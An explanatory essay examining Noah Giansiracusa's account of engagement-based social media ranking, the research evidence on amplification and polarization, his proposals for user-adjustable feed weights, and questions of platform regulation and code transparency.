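# Noah Giansiracusa on recommendation algorithms, amplification and platform regulation

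## How does Giansiracusa explain what a social media feed does, and is he right?

Noah Giansiracusa is a mathematician who writes for the general public about the algorithms that rank what people see online. He teaches at Bentley University, a business school near Boston, and is a faculty associate at Harvard. According to his profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, he has a doctorate from Brown University in algebraic geometry, the branch of pure mathematics that studies shapes defined by polynomial equations. His book *How Algorithms Create and Prevent Fake News* (2021) combines journalism and research on false news and the software that spreads or detects it. Chapter 4 covers the history of YouTube's recommendation algorithm, investigations of how it works in practice, and conspiracy videos around Brazil's 2018 election and the US elections of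 2016 and 2020. Chapter 8 covers false news across social media and the use of algorithms to detect and slow it. *Robin Hood Math* (2025) covers a wider range of subjects, including credit scores, college rankings and medical risk, and sets out the formula by which he says every social media feed works.

The software behind a social media feed is a recommender system, which chooses and orders the posts, videos or products that a user sees. Social networks once used chronological feeds, which show posts from followed accounts newest first, and Twitter (now X) more or less did so until 2016. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that networks began ranking posts because users had too much to read. Instagram reported that by 2016, before it introduced ranking,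 its users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds.

### The formula

In *How To Beat the Algorithms That Are Designed To Exploit Us*, his 2025 summary of *Robin Hood Math*, Giansiracusa says that social media algorithms all rely on "one single mathematical formula". The formula is a weighted sum, which he introduces with an example about choosing a dog. Science News Explores' *Understanding algorithms*, a 2026 article for young readers, retells the example. A family ranks three breeds from 1 to 3 on how good they are with children, how well they guard the house and how well their need for exercise suits the family. It then gives each factor a weight according to how much it matters, multiplies each rank by that weight and adds up the results. The St. Bernard wins with 7 points if every factor counts equally, but the golden retriever beats it by 9 points to 8 if being good with children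 counts double.

In a feed, probabilities take the place of the ranks. For each candidate post the software estimates the chance that this particular user will like it, the chance that she will comment on it, the chance that she will share it, and so on through the reactions that the platform records. The collective name for these reactions, which also include clicks and viewing time, is engagement. Each type of reaction has a weight, a number that the company sets and that fixes how much the predicted reaction counts. The software multiplies every probability by its weight and adds the products:

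score = P(like) × weight(like) + P(comment) × weight(comment) + P(share) × weight(share) + …

It then sorts the posts by score, with the highest at the top. This is engagement-based ranking.

Suppose a user's feed has room at the top for one of two posts, a family photo or a political quarrel. The platform gives each like a weight of 1 and each comment or share a weight of 5 (these numbers are invented).

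| Reaction | Weight | Photo: probability | Photo: product | Quarrel: probability | Quarrel: product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Comment | 5 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Share | 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| **Score** | | | **0.45** | | **0.95** |

The quarrel ranks first, although the user is three times as likely to like the photo. Comments supply 0.60 of the quarrel's 0.95 points, and the sum counts a furious comment the same as a warm one. In Science News Explores, Giansiracusa advises users to completely ignore posts they dislike, because the ranking system will tend to count even a hostile comment as interest and send more of the same.

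The probabilities in the table are far too high for a real platform. Narayanan puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post below 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. The order of the posts depends only on how the scores compare, so the arithmetic works the same way with smaller numbers.

The engineering effort goes into estimating the probabilities, which is the hard part. The software estimates them from signals, which are pieces of data about the user or the post, such as whom the user follows, where she lives and what language a video is in. The most important signal is what she has reacted to before. Narayanan summarizes the method as asking how users similar to this one engaged with posts similar to this post.

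Giansiracusa describes the structure correctly, at least for the platforms whose workings have become public. Internal Facebook documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen describe a score of this kind, which the company introduced in 2018 under the name "meaningful social interactions". At one point, a reshare counted 30 times as much as a like. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's system in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

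"One single formula" is a little too simple. YouTube ranks videos mainly by how long it expects a person to watch, which is only loosely a sum of weighted probabilities. Every large platform also runs steps before and after the scoring. A cruder filter first cuts the available posts down to a few hundred, and only those are scored. Later adjustments keep one prolific account from filling the page and push down posts that other software has flagged, for instance as likely hate speech. Facebook also multiplied its sum by a number for how close the user was to the poster. Narayanan thinks the engagement calculation may be a small fraction of a platform's code but still calls it the core logic, which seems a fair defence of Giansiracusa's simplification.

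### Why platforms rank by engagement

Giansiracusa says the motive is advertising. The apps are free, and other companies pay to place advertisements in or beside the feed. "The more time you spend on the app, the more ads you will see," he tells Science News Explores, which makes you more likely to click on one eventually. Users have different goals. He uses LinkedIn to make useful contacts, Facebook to see family pictures and TikTok to be entertained, and he jokes that he has never opened TikTok to spend as many minutes there as possible.

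He had made much the same argument about journalism four years before the feed formula, in the first chapter of his 2021 book. When the blog publisher Gawker began to pay its writers bonuses for pageviews and displayed each writer's live numbers on a board in the office, an accurate article earned nothing extra for being accurate. Errors could even increase a writer's bonus, because annoyed readers who came to the comments to correct them generated more clicks.

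Narayanan accepts the commercial motive and adds a technical reason. A company may care about next year's revenue or whether its users are content, but it has no good way to trace either back to the decision to show one person a particular post. It uses engagement as a proxy because engagement can be measured immediately for every post. Companies know the proxy is imperfect. In a long-running test, Facebook found that sending people more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year, so a firm that maximised engagement now could lose money later.

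Another Facebook episode is better evidence for Giansiracusa's explanation. In early 2021 the company trained software to recognise posts that surveyed users had called "bad for the world". Demoting those posts worked, but people then opened the app less often, and Facebook deployed a weaker version.

### What the ranking promotes

The sharper part of Giansiracusa's account is the "vicious cycle" he describes in *Robin Hood Math*. The passage is from a TIME excerpt of the book that appears in Berkman Klein Center's *How the Secret Algorithms Behind Social Media Actually Work*. He compares some posts to junk food. When a user clicks on one, the estimated probability that she will click on similar posts goes up. Those posts then rise in her feed, where she finds them harder to resist, and the feed fills with "digital dreck".

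The evidence for the several steps in that story is uneven. One step is that engagement-based ranking promotes material that users, on reflection, would rather not see. Milli and colleagues tested this directly. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed and the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, in random order, for their emotion, their politics and whether they wanted to see more like them. Comparing the two sets takes account of whom people choose to follow, which earlier studies of anger and virality had not done.

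The ranked tweets were 0.47 standard deviations angrier (a standard deviation is the typical spread of the ratings) and 0.24 standard deviations more hostile towards the other political side. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was large, at 0.75. Readers also felt somewhat worse about their political opponents after reading the ranked tweets.

The evidence on what people want is more mixed than the phrase "digital dreck" suggests. Participants rated the ranked tweets very slightly higher overall than the chronological ones (by 0.06 standard deviations). They preferred the chronological selection only for political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. The experiment therefore supports Giansiracusa on political tweets but offers him little support on the rest. The results also cast some doubt on the idea that ranking tweets by people's considered wishes would solve the problem.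 When the researchers re-sorted the tweets by what each person said they wanted, anger fell, but hostility fell mostly because attacks on the reader's own side disappeared, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and the audit captured each feed at a single moment.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues studied moral values instead of emotions in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026). In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X filled in a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tradition, security and caring for others, and installed an extension that recorded their "Following" feed and the algorithmic "For You" feed. A language model scored the posts for the same values. People mostly followed accounts that matched their stated values, but posts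 at odds with those values were more likely to receive algorithmic amplification, the extra reach a post gets because a ranking system promotes it. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues had already found, in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), that feeds ranked by users' chosen values differ substantially from engagement-driven ones.

The breakdown by type of reaction shows how this could happen. *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) reports that likes and reposts generally went to posts that matched the user's values. Replies matched less well, and among Democrats they went, on average, to posts slightly opposed to their values, because people were using replies to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*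 (2026), but they would contribute as much to a weighted score as all other reactions together if each reply carried about 14 times the average weight of the others. Companies have used weights that large. Facebook once gave reshares a weight of 30.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, gave the study unusual confirmation from the company's side. He responded that the reply predictor had been the largest single cause of "ragebait", posts that provoke people into responding, and that X had since cut ragebait by an order of magnitude by multiplying that predictor by 15 for posts from friends. The size of the reduction is his own figure. If it is roughly right, changing one term in the sum changed the character of the feed, as Giansiracusa's account would lead us to expect.

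Epstein and colleagues observed feeds without altering them, so the loop from angry replies to more angry posts is their proposed explanation, and they did not see it happen. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) summarises their finding by saying that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. That goes beyond the data, because the great majority of interactions were likes and reposts of posts that people agreed with.

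### Whose clicks drive the cycle?

The next step in Giansiracusa's explanation is the user's own weakness for junk. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, 2026) combined surveys and interviews with an exercise in building a news feed, and the young adults who took part often said they engaged with low-quality content they did not endorse. These self-reports fit the junk-food comparison, but they don't show that clicking makes the craving worse.

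An experiment by the psychologist William Brady is evidence against that step. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling* reports that people with an engagement-based feed saw more toxic posts but did not interact with them any more than other participants did. Hardly anyone in the study reacted to such posts. Small groups at the edges of a network seem to post most of the extreme material and do most of the reacting to it. Since the software estimates how likely a person is to engage with a post partly from the behaviour of similar people, a user could get a feed full of quarrels she never joined. The cycle would then still exist, but it would depend on the behaviour of many users, and Giansiracusa's advice to watch one's own clicks would help less than he hopes.

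*Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) models a collective loop of this sort mathematically. News items rise in the ranking according to their popularity. A click adds 1 to an item's popularity, and a like or share adds a further amount, η, that the platform chooses. The model assumes that people click more on items that match their leanings and on items near the top, and that people with extreme beliefs are more willing to like and share. Raising η increases total engagement, but it also gives people with extreme beliefs more influence over the ranking. Extreme items climb, moderate readers find them at the top and click, and the average item that people read drifts further from the truth, without any individual having to develop a taste for junk.

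The debate over YouTube raises a similar doubt about how much to blame the software. Around the time of Giansiracusa's first book, many researchers and journalists suspected that YouTube's recommendations led ordinary viewers step by step into political extremism. Later studies, summarised by Milli and colleagues, found that viewers often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links on other sites, so deliberate choice may explain much of what people blamed on the algorithm. Giansiracusa seems not to have published a view on these findings, which bear directly on the subject of the book's fourth chapter.

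### From what people see to what they think

The formula doesn't cover whether a feed changes anyone's attitudes. The best experimental evidence that a feed can do so comes from Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. They re-sorted people's feeds on X without the company's help. A browser extension intercepted the "For You" feed as it loaded, and a language model scored each political post on eight features, such as partisan hostility and support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four of the eight counted as hostile. At the start, such posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

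The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 participants, and the first three days served as a baseline. In one arm, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other, it inserted extra hostile posts, which raised exposure by 23%. Control groups in each arm kept their normal feeds. Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Relative to their controls, those who saw less hostility rated the party 2.11 degrees warmer, and those who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers compare each shift to about three years of the long-run rise in partisan dislike in the United States. Participants' anger and sadness also changed while they were scrolling, but the researchers detected no effect on emotions after the experiment.

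Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, called the result "surprisingly clean" in a comment for Science Media Centre Spain. The effects in the two arms do mirror each other, but the result is close to the limit of what the experiment could detect, with a 95% confidence interval for the warming effect of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. One exploratory result also gives some reason to doubt that hostile posts rise because hostility draws more engagement. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. Piccardi and colleagues showed that hostile posts affect the people who see them, but not that X's formula favours those posts over calmer political ones. The Twitter audit remains the stronger evidence for that claim.

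Other experiments have found no lasting effect on attitudes, including a large one that gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed before the 2020 election. Several researchers reply that such experiments miss the main way ranking affects people. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that people who post learn from the ranking what will spread, and that this gradually changes what is available for everyone to read. A participant who gets a chronological feed for three months still reads posts by people who write for the ranked feed.

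The argument is plausible, but it could be used to explain away almost any null result from a short trial. Testing it requires a change that reached a whole platform at once, such as Facebook's 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions". Germano and colleagues study that switch using Italian and American surveys. They find that people who relied on the internet for political news, Facebook in particular, afterwards became more extreme in their stated positions and more hostile to the other side than people who did not. The surveys cannot fully rule out the effects of other events on online news readers after 2018, so the finding is suggestive but much weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give.

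Narayanan thinks the usual question of whether to blame users or the algorithm is badly framed. He compares a platform to road traffic, a complex system in which adding a road can slow everyone down. He considers "People on Twitter are too negative" and "the Twitter algorithm rewards negativity" partial descriptions of the same process, in which readers, posters and software keep adjusting to each other. Giansiracusa's formula is compatible with this view, but it covers only one step, calculating the order of the posts from the probabilities and the weights. It cannot be used to predict what the feed will look like some months after a company changes a weight, because by then people will be posting different things.

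Facebook's engineers ran into this problem. They meant the 2018 formula to bring back posts from friends and family, but the following year the company realised that viral posts were much more likely to be misinformation or otherwise harmful. In 2020 it cut the weight of a reshare from 30 to 1.5 but left the weight of a comment high. Narayanan suspects that this change also backfired, because posting something divisive is a reliable way to get comments. A former social media producer has described Fox News doing this on purpose.

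## What control over ranking does he want users to have?

Giansiracusa thinks Facebook's users should have had a say when the company cut the weight of a reshare from 30 to 1.5. In early 2022 he published an opinion article in The Boston Globe calling on Facebook to let people adjust the ranking of their own feeds, and that May he explained the plan to the journalist Julia Angwin in The Markup's *Shopping for an Algorithm* (2022). Angwin had a practical interest because YouTube kept recommending videos full of hatred towards women and immigrants to her 14-year-old son. Short of blocking YouTube, she could only open his page and reject the channels one at a time.

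### Switches, weights and presets

Giansiracusa's plan starts with a separate switch for each signal that Facebook's software uses about a user, such as her searches, past reactions and demographic details. She could withhold her demographic details and leave the rest on, or turn off everything personal. If she turned off everything personal, the software would order her friends' posts using the posts themselves and how other people have responded to them.

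He also wants users to set the weights in the ranking formula. Someone who dislikes political arguments with strangers could lower the weights on long comments and angry reactions, and someone who mainly wants news of relatives could raise the weight on closeness to the poster. He would even let people adjust the strength of the filters for hate speech and misinformation.

The invented example of the photo and the quarrel shows what a change of weights can do. With likes at 1 and comments and shares at 5, the quarrel scored 0.95 and the photo 0.45. Suppose the user leaves likes alone but lowers comments to 0.5 and shares to 1:

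photo: 0.30 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.32

quarrel: 0.10 × 1 + 0.12 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.21

The photo now comes first, although the software still predicts that she is six times as likely to comment on the quarrel. She doesn't need to choose the weights precisely. If comments and shares carry the same weight, the photo comes first whenever that weight is below about 1.4.

Changing a weight can also demote posts that users want to see. A friend's request for advice, like the quarrel, ranks high because it is likely to attract comments, so lowering the weight on comments would push both down. Lowering the weight on angry reactions or raising the weight on closeness would demote fewer wanted posts.

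For people who don't want to adjust each switch and weight themselves, Giansiracusa proposes presets such as "maximal privacy", "news junkie" and "friends and family", each of which would set them all at once.

He says the plan would be "amazingly simple to implement", because Facebook already makes all these choices behind the scenes. That seems right for the weights, which are applied after the software has made its predictions, so the company would only have to store a separate set of numbers for each user. The switches look harder, because a model trained on many signals may predict badly without some of them unless engineers have trained it to handle missing signals, and ten switches allow 1,024 combinations. Offering only a few presets would make this much easier.

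### What a switch leaves on

Even a switch that works may hide less than the user expects. If she turns off her age and location, the platform still has data on which accounts she follows, what language she reads and which videos she watches to the end. Together these may reveal her age and location well enough to produce nearly the same feed. An essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that compares the parts of a feed to the parts of a car illustrates how much behavioural data would remain. TikTok shows one video at a time until the user swipes, so it can measure how long she is willing to watch each one. How well the remaining signals could replace a missing one would vary by platform, and Giansiracusa seems not to have discussed the problem.

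Turning off all personalisation would avoid it, but the ranking would then depend largely on popularity, which in the model by Germano and colleagues gives people with extreme beliefs extra influence. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Fixing the Feeds* (2025) adds that limits on personalisation can backfire, because tailored recommendations tend to make users more satisfied and help them find good material. Users could well find a "maximal privacy" feed less pleasant.

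The weights affect only the scoring, not the stages before and after it. On X's "For You" feed, only half of the candidate posts come from sources the user has opted in to see. A user who raised the weight on closeness could reorder the candidates but couldn't add a friend's post that the first stage had left out. After the scoring, the company inserts advertisements and sometimes posts of its own choosing. Leaked TikTok documents describe staff "heating" videos, or pushing them into feeds until they reach a certain number of views. The 2022 plan wouldn't give users control over either stage.

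### Haugen's chronological feed

Frances Haugen, the whistleblower, had argued for a chronological feed. Giansiracusa told Angwin that his plan was "very far" from hers because it keeps engagement-based ranking and lets users decide which kinds of engagement count. He called it a compromise with Facebook. The company would keep its data, its predictions and a feed designed to hold people's attention, whereas a chronological feed would make most of that system useless.

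Platforms have a commercial reason to prefer his version. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* that Meta and other companies have repeatedly said users claim to want a feed without algorithms but engage less when they get one. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, similarly warned reporters in Australia, where the government plans to make algorithmic ranking opt-in, that removing the ranked feed would make the app less engaging (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram Chief warns against eliminating algorithms*). That warning may not persuade the government, which may want people to scroll less.

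A better argument against chronological feeds comes from the 2020 election experiment that found no lasting effect on attitudes. Academic researchers working with Meta recruited more than 20,000 consenting users on Facebook and a similar number on Instagram. They gave some a chronological feed for three months and left the others with the usual ranking. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the apps. On Facebook, they also saw about 15% more political content and over two thirds more content from untrustworthy sources. Uncivil posts, however, became rarer.

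In *The Case for Mandating Finer-Grained Control Over Social Media Algorithms*, Diab (2024) recounts that Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, claimed people would see more hate speech and misinformation without algorithmic feeds. The experiment supports him on misinformation, but the drop in incivility counts against his claim about hate speech, as does the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues.

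Untrustworthy material probably increased in part because a chronological feed doesn't push down flagged posts and rewards whoever posts most often. DiResta and Kramer (2026) also mention the second drawback in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*. Giansiracusa's plan would avoid both problems for most users, which is an advantage over Haugen's. But he would also let people weaken the misinformation filter, and anyone who did so would lose some of that protection.

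### Would it make feeds better?

Giansiracusa asked what the point of his plan would be if the feed still ran on engagement, machine learning and personal data. He conceded that it would not solve all the problems, "not even close", and that he did not know "what would happen at an aggregate, global scale". He defended it by arguing that people distrust Facebook for opposite reasons. Liberals think it does too little about misinformation, conservatives think it censors too much, and some groups are more vulnerable to hate speech than others, so each person might as well choose for herself. This is a good argument for taking the decision away from the company, but it is much less reassuring to someone who worries about what feeds do to public debate.

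Newer experiments suggest that a feed can be less unpleasant without returning to chronological order. William Brady and colleagues recruited 2,000 Republicans and Democrats who used Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds for it, and assigned each to one of three purpose-built ranking algorithms for two months around the 2024 US election. According to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, redesigned ranking reduced the amplification of toxic and divisive posts, and users enjoyed their feeds more. Because the researchers chose the feeds, the result better supports offering users a good preset than expecting them to find good settings themselves.

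Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues came closer to testing adjustable weights. As The AI Pulse, a newsletter, describes the method, 391 participants set a slider between −1 and +1 for each of 19 values, such as tradition or security. A language model had scored posts for the same values, and the researchers used both sets of numbers to re-sort each person's X feed. Participants weighted the content of posts, while Giansiracusa mostly wants to weight the reader's expected reactions. Weighting content may suit his purpose better, since it would not rank a friend's request for advice lower just because people are likely to answer it.

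The plan's overall effect remains uncertain. It also depends on how posters adapt to the ranking, the process Clementson stresses, and so probably on how many people use the controls. If only a few users turned down the weight on comments, politicians and publishers would have as much reason as before to provoke quarrels. If most users did, quarrels would lose much of their audience, and feeds might improve even for people who had never changed a setting.

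### Would people drift apart?

Angwin asked whether adjustable feeds would deepen polarisation by giving everyone a separate view of reality. Giansiracusa replied that people were already losing trust in any single large platform and looking for alternatives. Under his plan, he and a neighbour with very different politics would at least stay on the same network. Each would still see the other's posts, though their feeds would rank them differently.

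A post far down a long feed may as well be missing, although ranking it lower separates people less than moving to another network does. There is some evidence for Angwin's worry. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted feeds by readers' stated wishes, the change mainly spared readers attacks on their own side. People with finer controls might do the same to themselves. Someone who weakens the misinformation filter will also probably share some of what she finds, so her choice affects her friends too.

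### Would anyone use the controls?

Critics also say users would find the settings daunting, to which Giansiracusa answers with the presets. The evidence suggests these might not be enough. Jonathan Stray, a researcher at Berkeley who studies recommender systems, told Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that only 1% or 2% of users use the controls platforms already offer. The computer scientist Karrie Karahalios says in FiveThirtyEight's *Facebook's Algorithm Is Broken* (2021) that Facebook had quite a lot of options, but that studies found most users did not know how they worked.

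Better design may help. Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Designing Usable Controls for Customizable Social Media Feeds*, built controls into a Bluesky feed so that people could adjust it as they browsed, and their user study suggests that this gave people a greater sense of agency. Princeton University's *What happens when social media users take back control?* describes Bonsai, a tool that builds a feed from a description in plain English, such as a request for funny posts about dogs and news of Arsenal football club, but its lead developer, Omar El Malki, concedes that not all users are ready to make the effort. Studies of volunteers can show that a control works for people who try it, but they provide little evidence of how many people would try it.

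If 98% of users never change a setting, the company still decides what almost everyone sees. Stray's first conclusion is that platforms have to get the defaults right. Giansiracusa did not tell Angwin which preset a new user should start with, though for most people that would matter more than all the other options. Australia's plan would make the unranked feed the default.

### What users can adjust in 2026

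Facebook was already offering or testing some of the controls he asked for. In March 2021 it made it easier to switch to a "Most Recent" feed and let users pick up to 30 friends or pages to prioritise. Clegg said that people could now "in effect, override the algorithm", as Connecticut Public (2021) reported. That November Facebook began testing a way for users to see more posts from friends and family and fewer from groups and pages, according to the BBC's *Facebook gives users 'more control' over news feed*. The test resembled the closeness setting that Giansiracusa proposed a few months later. But he was right that Facebook had not let individuals set the weights on comments or angry reactions.

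The nearest thing to Giansiracusa's switches is Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which obliges the largest online platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system "not based on profiling", meaning without using personal data to assess what the user is like. That resembles turning off all his personal switches at once, but it doesn't let a user withhold one signal and keep the others. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their ranking and, where they offer several options, to let users change between them easily. It does not oblige them to offer adjustable weights.

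Bluesky has gone furthest with presets. According to Knight Lab's *Bluesky*, users have built more than 100,000 feeds, and any of the network's 44 million users can choose from them. *Bluesky leans into AI with Attie, an app for building custom feeds* reports that people can also make new feeds by typing instructions into Bluesky's Attie app. Unlike in Giansiracusa's plan, users don't depend on the company's own menu. However, having so many feeds may bring back the problem that presets were supposed to solve.

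The closest match to his adjustable weights is MySky, a Bluesky feed that Stray built with Renée DiResta of Georgetown University. Users set sliders for where posts come from. In one example, 30% come from accounts the user follows, 20% from posts that those accounts liked, 25% from authors and topics she has liked, and 25% from what is popular across the network. Raising one share lowers the others. Further sliders set how much the ranking favours engaging posts, constructive posts and politics. MySky therefore gives users control over the selection of candidates, which the 2022 plan left to the company. It offers less precise control over reactions, because a single slider covers likes, shares and comments. The user in the example could not turn down comments alone, but she could turn down politics, which might get rid of the quarrel more directly. DiResta and Kramer report more than 60,000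 daily users, which is respectable for an experiment but far fewer than Instagram has.

Instagram has taken a different approach with "Your Algorithm", which lets people choose from topics that the app has identified from their activity. The feature was already in other parts of the app when Instagram extended it to the main feed in June 2026. Bell (2026) points out in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that users cannot ask it for more posts from the accounts they follow. Seeing more of friends and family is the simplest of Giansiracusa's wishes, and Facebook's 2021 test came closer to it than Instagram's feature does now. Instagram tested additions to the feature later in June 2026, but these also failed to meet some of users' biggest requests, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls*.

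### Changing the feed by changing one's behaviour

In *Robin Hood Math*, Giansiracusa gives advice that users can follow without any company's cooperation. "You can influence the Ps", he writes in a passage that Science News Explores quotes, meaning the probabilities in the formula. Users can do this by following his rule of ignoring posts they dislike.

In the example, this is much harder than moving a slider. With the platform's original weights and the other probabilities unchanged, the photo overtakes the quarrel only if the user's estimated chance of commenting on the quarrel falls from 12% to below 2%. She would have to resist commenting on many quarrels before the estimate fell that far, and the behaviour of similar users might keep it higher anyway. Giansiracusa acknowledges part of the difficulty. The platforms set the weights, and he says their algorithms keep "changing without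 our knowledge".

The rule also needs an exception. Ignoring a bad post is better than arguing under it, but pressing a button for rejecting it is probably better still. Stray says that the small X on Facebook and Instagram posts, which removes a post from the feed, also signals to the ranking system that the user did not want it. People use this button much more than other controls, and good evidence shows that it matches what they would say about a post in a survey. Facebook added "show more" and "show less" buttons in October 2022, according to SiliconANGLE's *Facebook adds ‘show more’ and ‘show less’ controls to personalize users’ Feeds* (2022).

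Giansiracusa's emphasis shifted between the 2022 plan and the 2025 book. In his summary of the book, he tells readers that knowing the formula can help them take control of their social media experience, and he asks nothing of the platforms. He seems neither to have withdrawn the earlier proposal nor to have campaigned for it since. A book of practical advice concentrates on what readers can do by themselves, so the shift may not mean that he changed his mind. But the advice is a poor substitute for the plan, because a user who follows it has to stop commenting on quarrels to see fewer of them. If she could set her own weights, she could join a quarrel occasionally without filling her feed with more.

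## What should the law require of platforms that rank content?

Giansiracusa encouraged Facebook to let users see and adjust the weights in his control panel, but he thinks the law should guarantee users the panel's switches for data sources. In *The Mathematics of Misinformation* (2022), an article for other mathematicians, he argues that Congress should require every large platform that ranks information with data-driven software to let users turn those sources on and off.

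He told The Markup that the switches would also work as disclosure, because a list of them would show people "what data the algorithms actually rely on". The list would be useful even if hardly anyone used the switches, because one journalist or regulator could read it on behalf of everyone else.

How much the list revealed would depend on the ranking system. Giansiracusa was describing a Facebook system with many separate signals, but the one X (2026) describes in its public documentation has no hand-built signals for judging relevance. Instead, a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, makes predictions from the sequence of posts the user has liked, replied to and shared. A panel for that system might have one large switch for "your activity" and a few small ones for things like followed topics. The user would learn that X uses her history, which she had probably guessed,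 but not what the model infers from it.

### Feeds and aeroplanes

Giansiracusa also makes a broader case for regulation, in reply to people who find algorithms too complicated to govern. He told Angwin that he knows nothing about aeronautics but flies because he trusts the government to regulate aircraft and the pilot to be properly trained. Nobody proposes abolishing aeroplanes because some crash. He likewise wants machine learning to be "more tightly inspected", though he did not tell her who should inspect it or what standard it should meet.

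The comparison is a good answer to the complaint about complexity, since passengers don't have to understand an engine for an inspector to check it. It is less useful as a model for the inspection itself, because feeds have no equivalent of a plane crash, an event that everyone agrees on how to define and whose cause investigators can usually find. Giansiracusa writes that misinformation is hard to measure largely because there is "no widely accepted definition" of it.

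Hate speech should be easier, because Facebook has a written policy against it, but his own work shows how misleading the numbers can be. Mark Zuckerberg and other Facebook officials repeatedly cited a success rate of about 94% for the software that detects hate speech. Suppose users publish 10,000 hateful posts and Facebook removes 400, of which its software found 376 and users reported the other 24. The software's share of the removals is 94%, yet 96% of the hateful posts are still up. According to leaked documents, Facebook actually removed around 3–5% of hate speech, and as little as half a percent in some places.

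Facebook replied that it also ranks suspect posts lower in the feed, and that the better measure is prevalence, the fraction of viewed posts that are hate speech. Giansiracusa accepts this point. Down-ranking can lower prevalence without removing any posts. But an inspector would have to choose among these measures before judging whether a feed had become safer, and platforms should not define the measure used to judge them.

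Finding the cause is even harder. In his Knight First Amendment Institute essay on recommendation algorithms, Narayanan writes that researchers are not close to being able to observe and explain the feedback loops between users and software, partly because their methods are immature and partly because platforms give them too little access. If a feed shows more angry posts after a company changes a weight in its algorithm, the cause could be the new weight or an outside event such as an election.

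Medicines may be a better comparison. The computer scientist Laura Edelson (2025), in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, mentions them alongside planes as things we want to benefit from without too much harm. A drug's side effects often show up only as a higher rate of illness among many patients, which is why regulators rely on trials. Platforms already run trials of a sort whenever they test a change on some of their users, as Facebook did with its notifications. A law could require them to hand over the results. Giansiracusa does not appear to have proposed this in his published work, but it would give his inspectors evidence to examine.

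An official who decides that a feed contains too much misinformation also has to decide what is false, whereas aviation regulators never have to judge anyone's opinions. That is a reason to prefer rules that ignore what a post is about. Bernoff reports in *Fivethirtyeight made suggestions on how to fix Facebook. Would they work?* that Giansiracusa proposed one such rule, limiting how many times people can reshare any article. Facebook studied a related measure internally, pushing posts down according to how many reshares separate them from the original poster. It found that this would cut civic misinformation by about 25% in links and about 50% in photos.

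Bernoff expects a cap on reshares to help but doubts that a government could impose it. Yet it looks easier to define and check than almost any other rule for feeds, though it would stop a genuine flood warning at the same point as a hoax.

### What published code leaves out

Publishing the software is one way to make inspection possible. X has done this more extensively than any other large platform, so its releases are the best test of what publication achieves.

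Twitter published its ranking code in March 2023. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, Narayanan explains that the code contained instructions for training the ranking models, but not the trained models or the records of user behaviour they had learned from. Releasing those would have violated users' privacy. Without them, nobody outside the company could run the system to find out why a particular tweet had reached a particular person. Twitter also held back most of the code for training the software that detects rule-breaking tweets, for fear that people would use the code to evade detection.

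Narayanan considered the list of weights the most valuable part of the release. Twitter stored it separately from the code because its staff adjusted the weights so often. According to the code, the system multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by between two and four. But people reading it could not tell how many more users would see those tweets, because the effect of a higher score depends on how users then react.

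In *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing called the code "highly redacted" and raised the possibility that the release was a distraction. Twitter was then closing the interface researchers had used to collect tweets.

PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that X published new code in January 2026 and that its owner, Elon Musk, promised an update every four weeks. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that this time the company removed the weights "for security reasons". Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Graz who simulates social networks, told Engadget that he had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needs. In May, X added a small trained model that outsiders can run and a formula with symbols in place of the weights' values.

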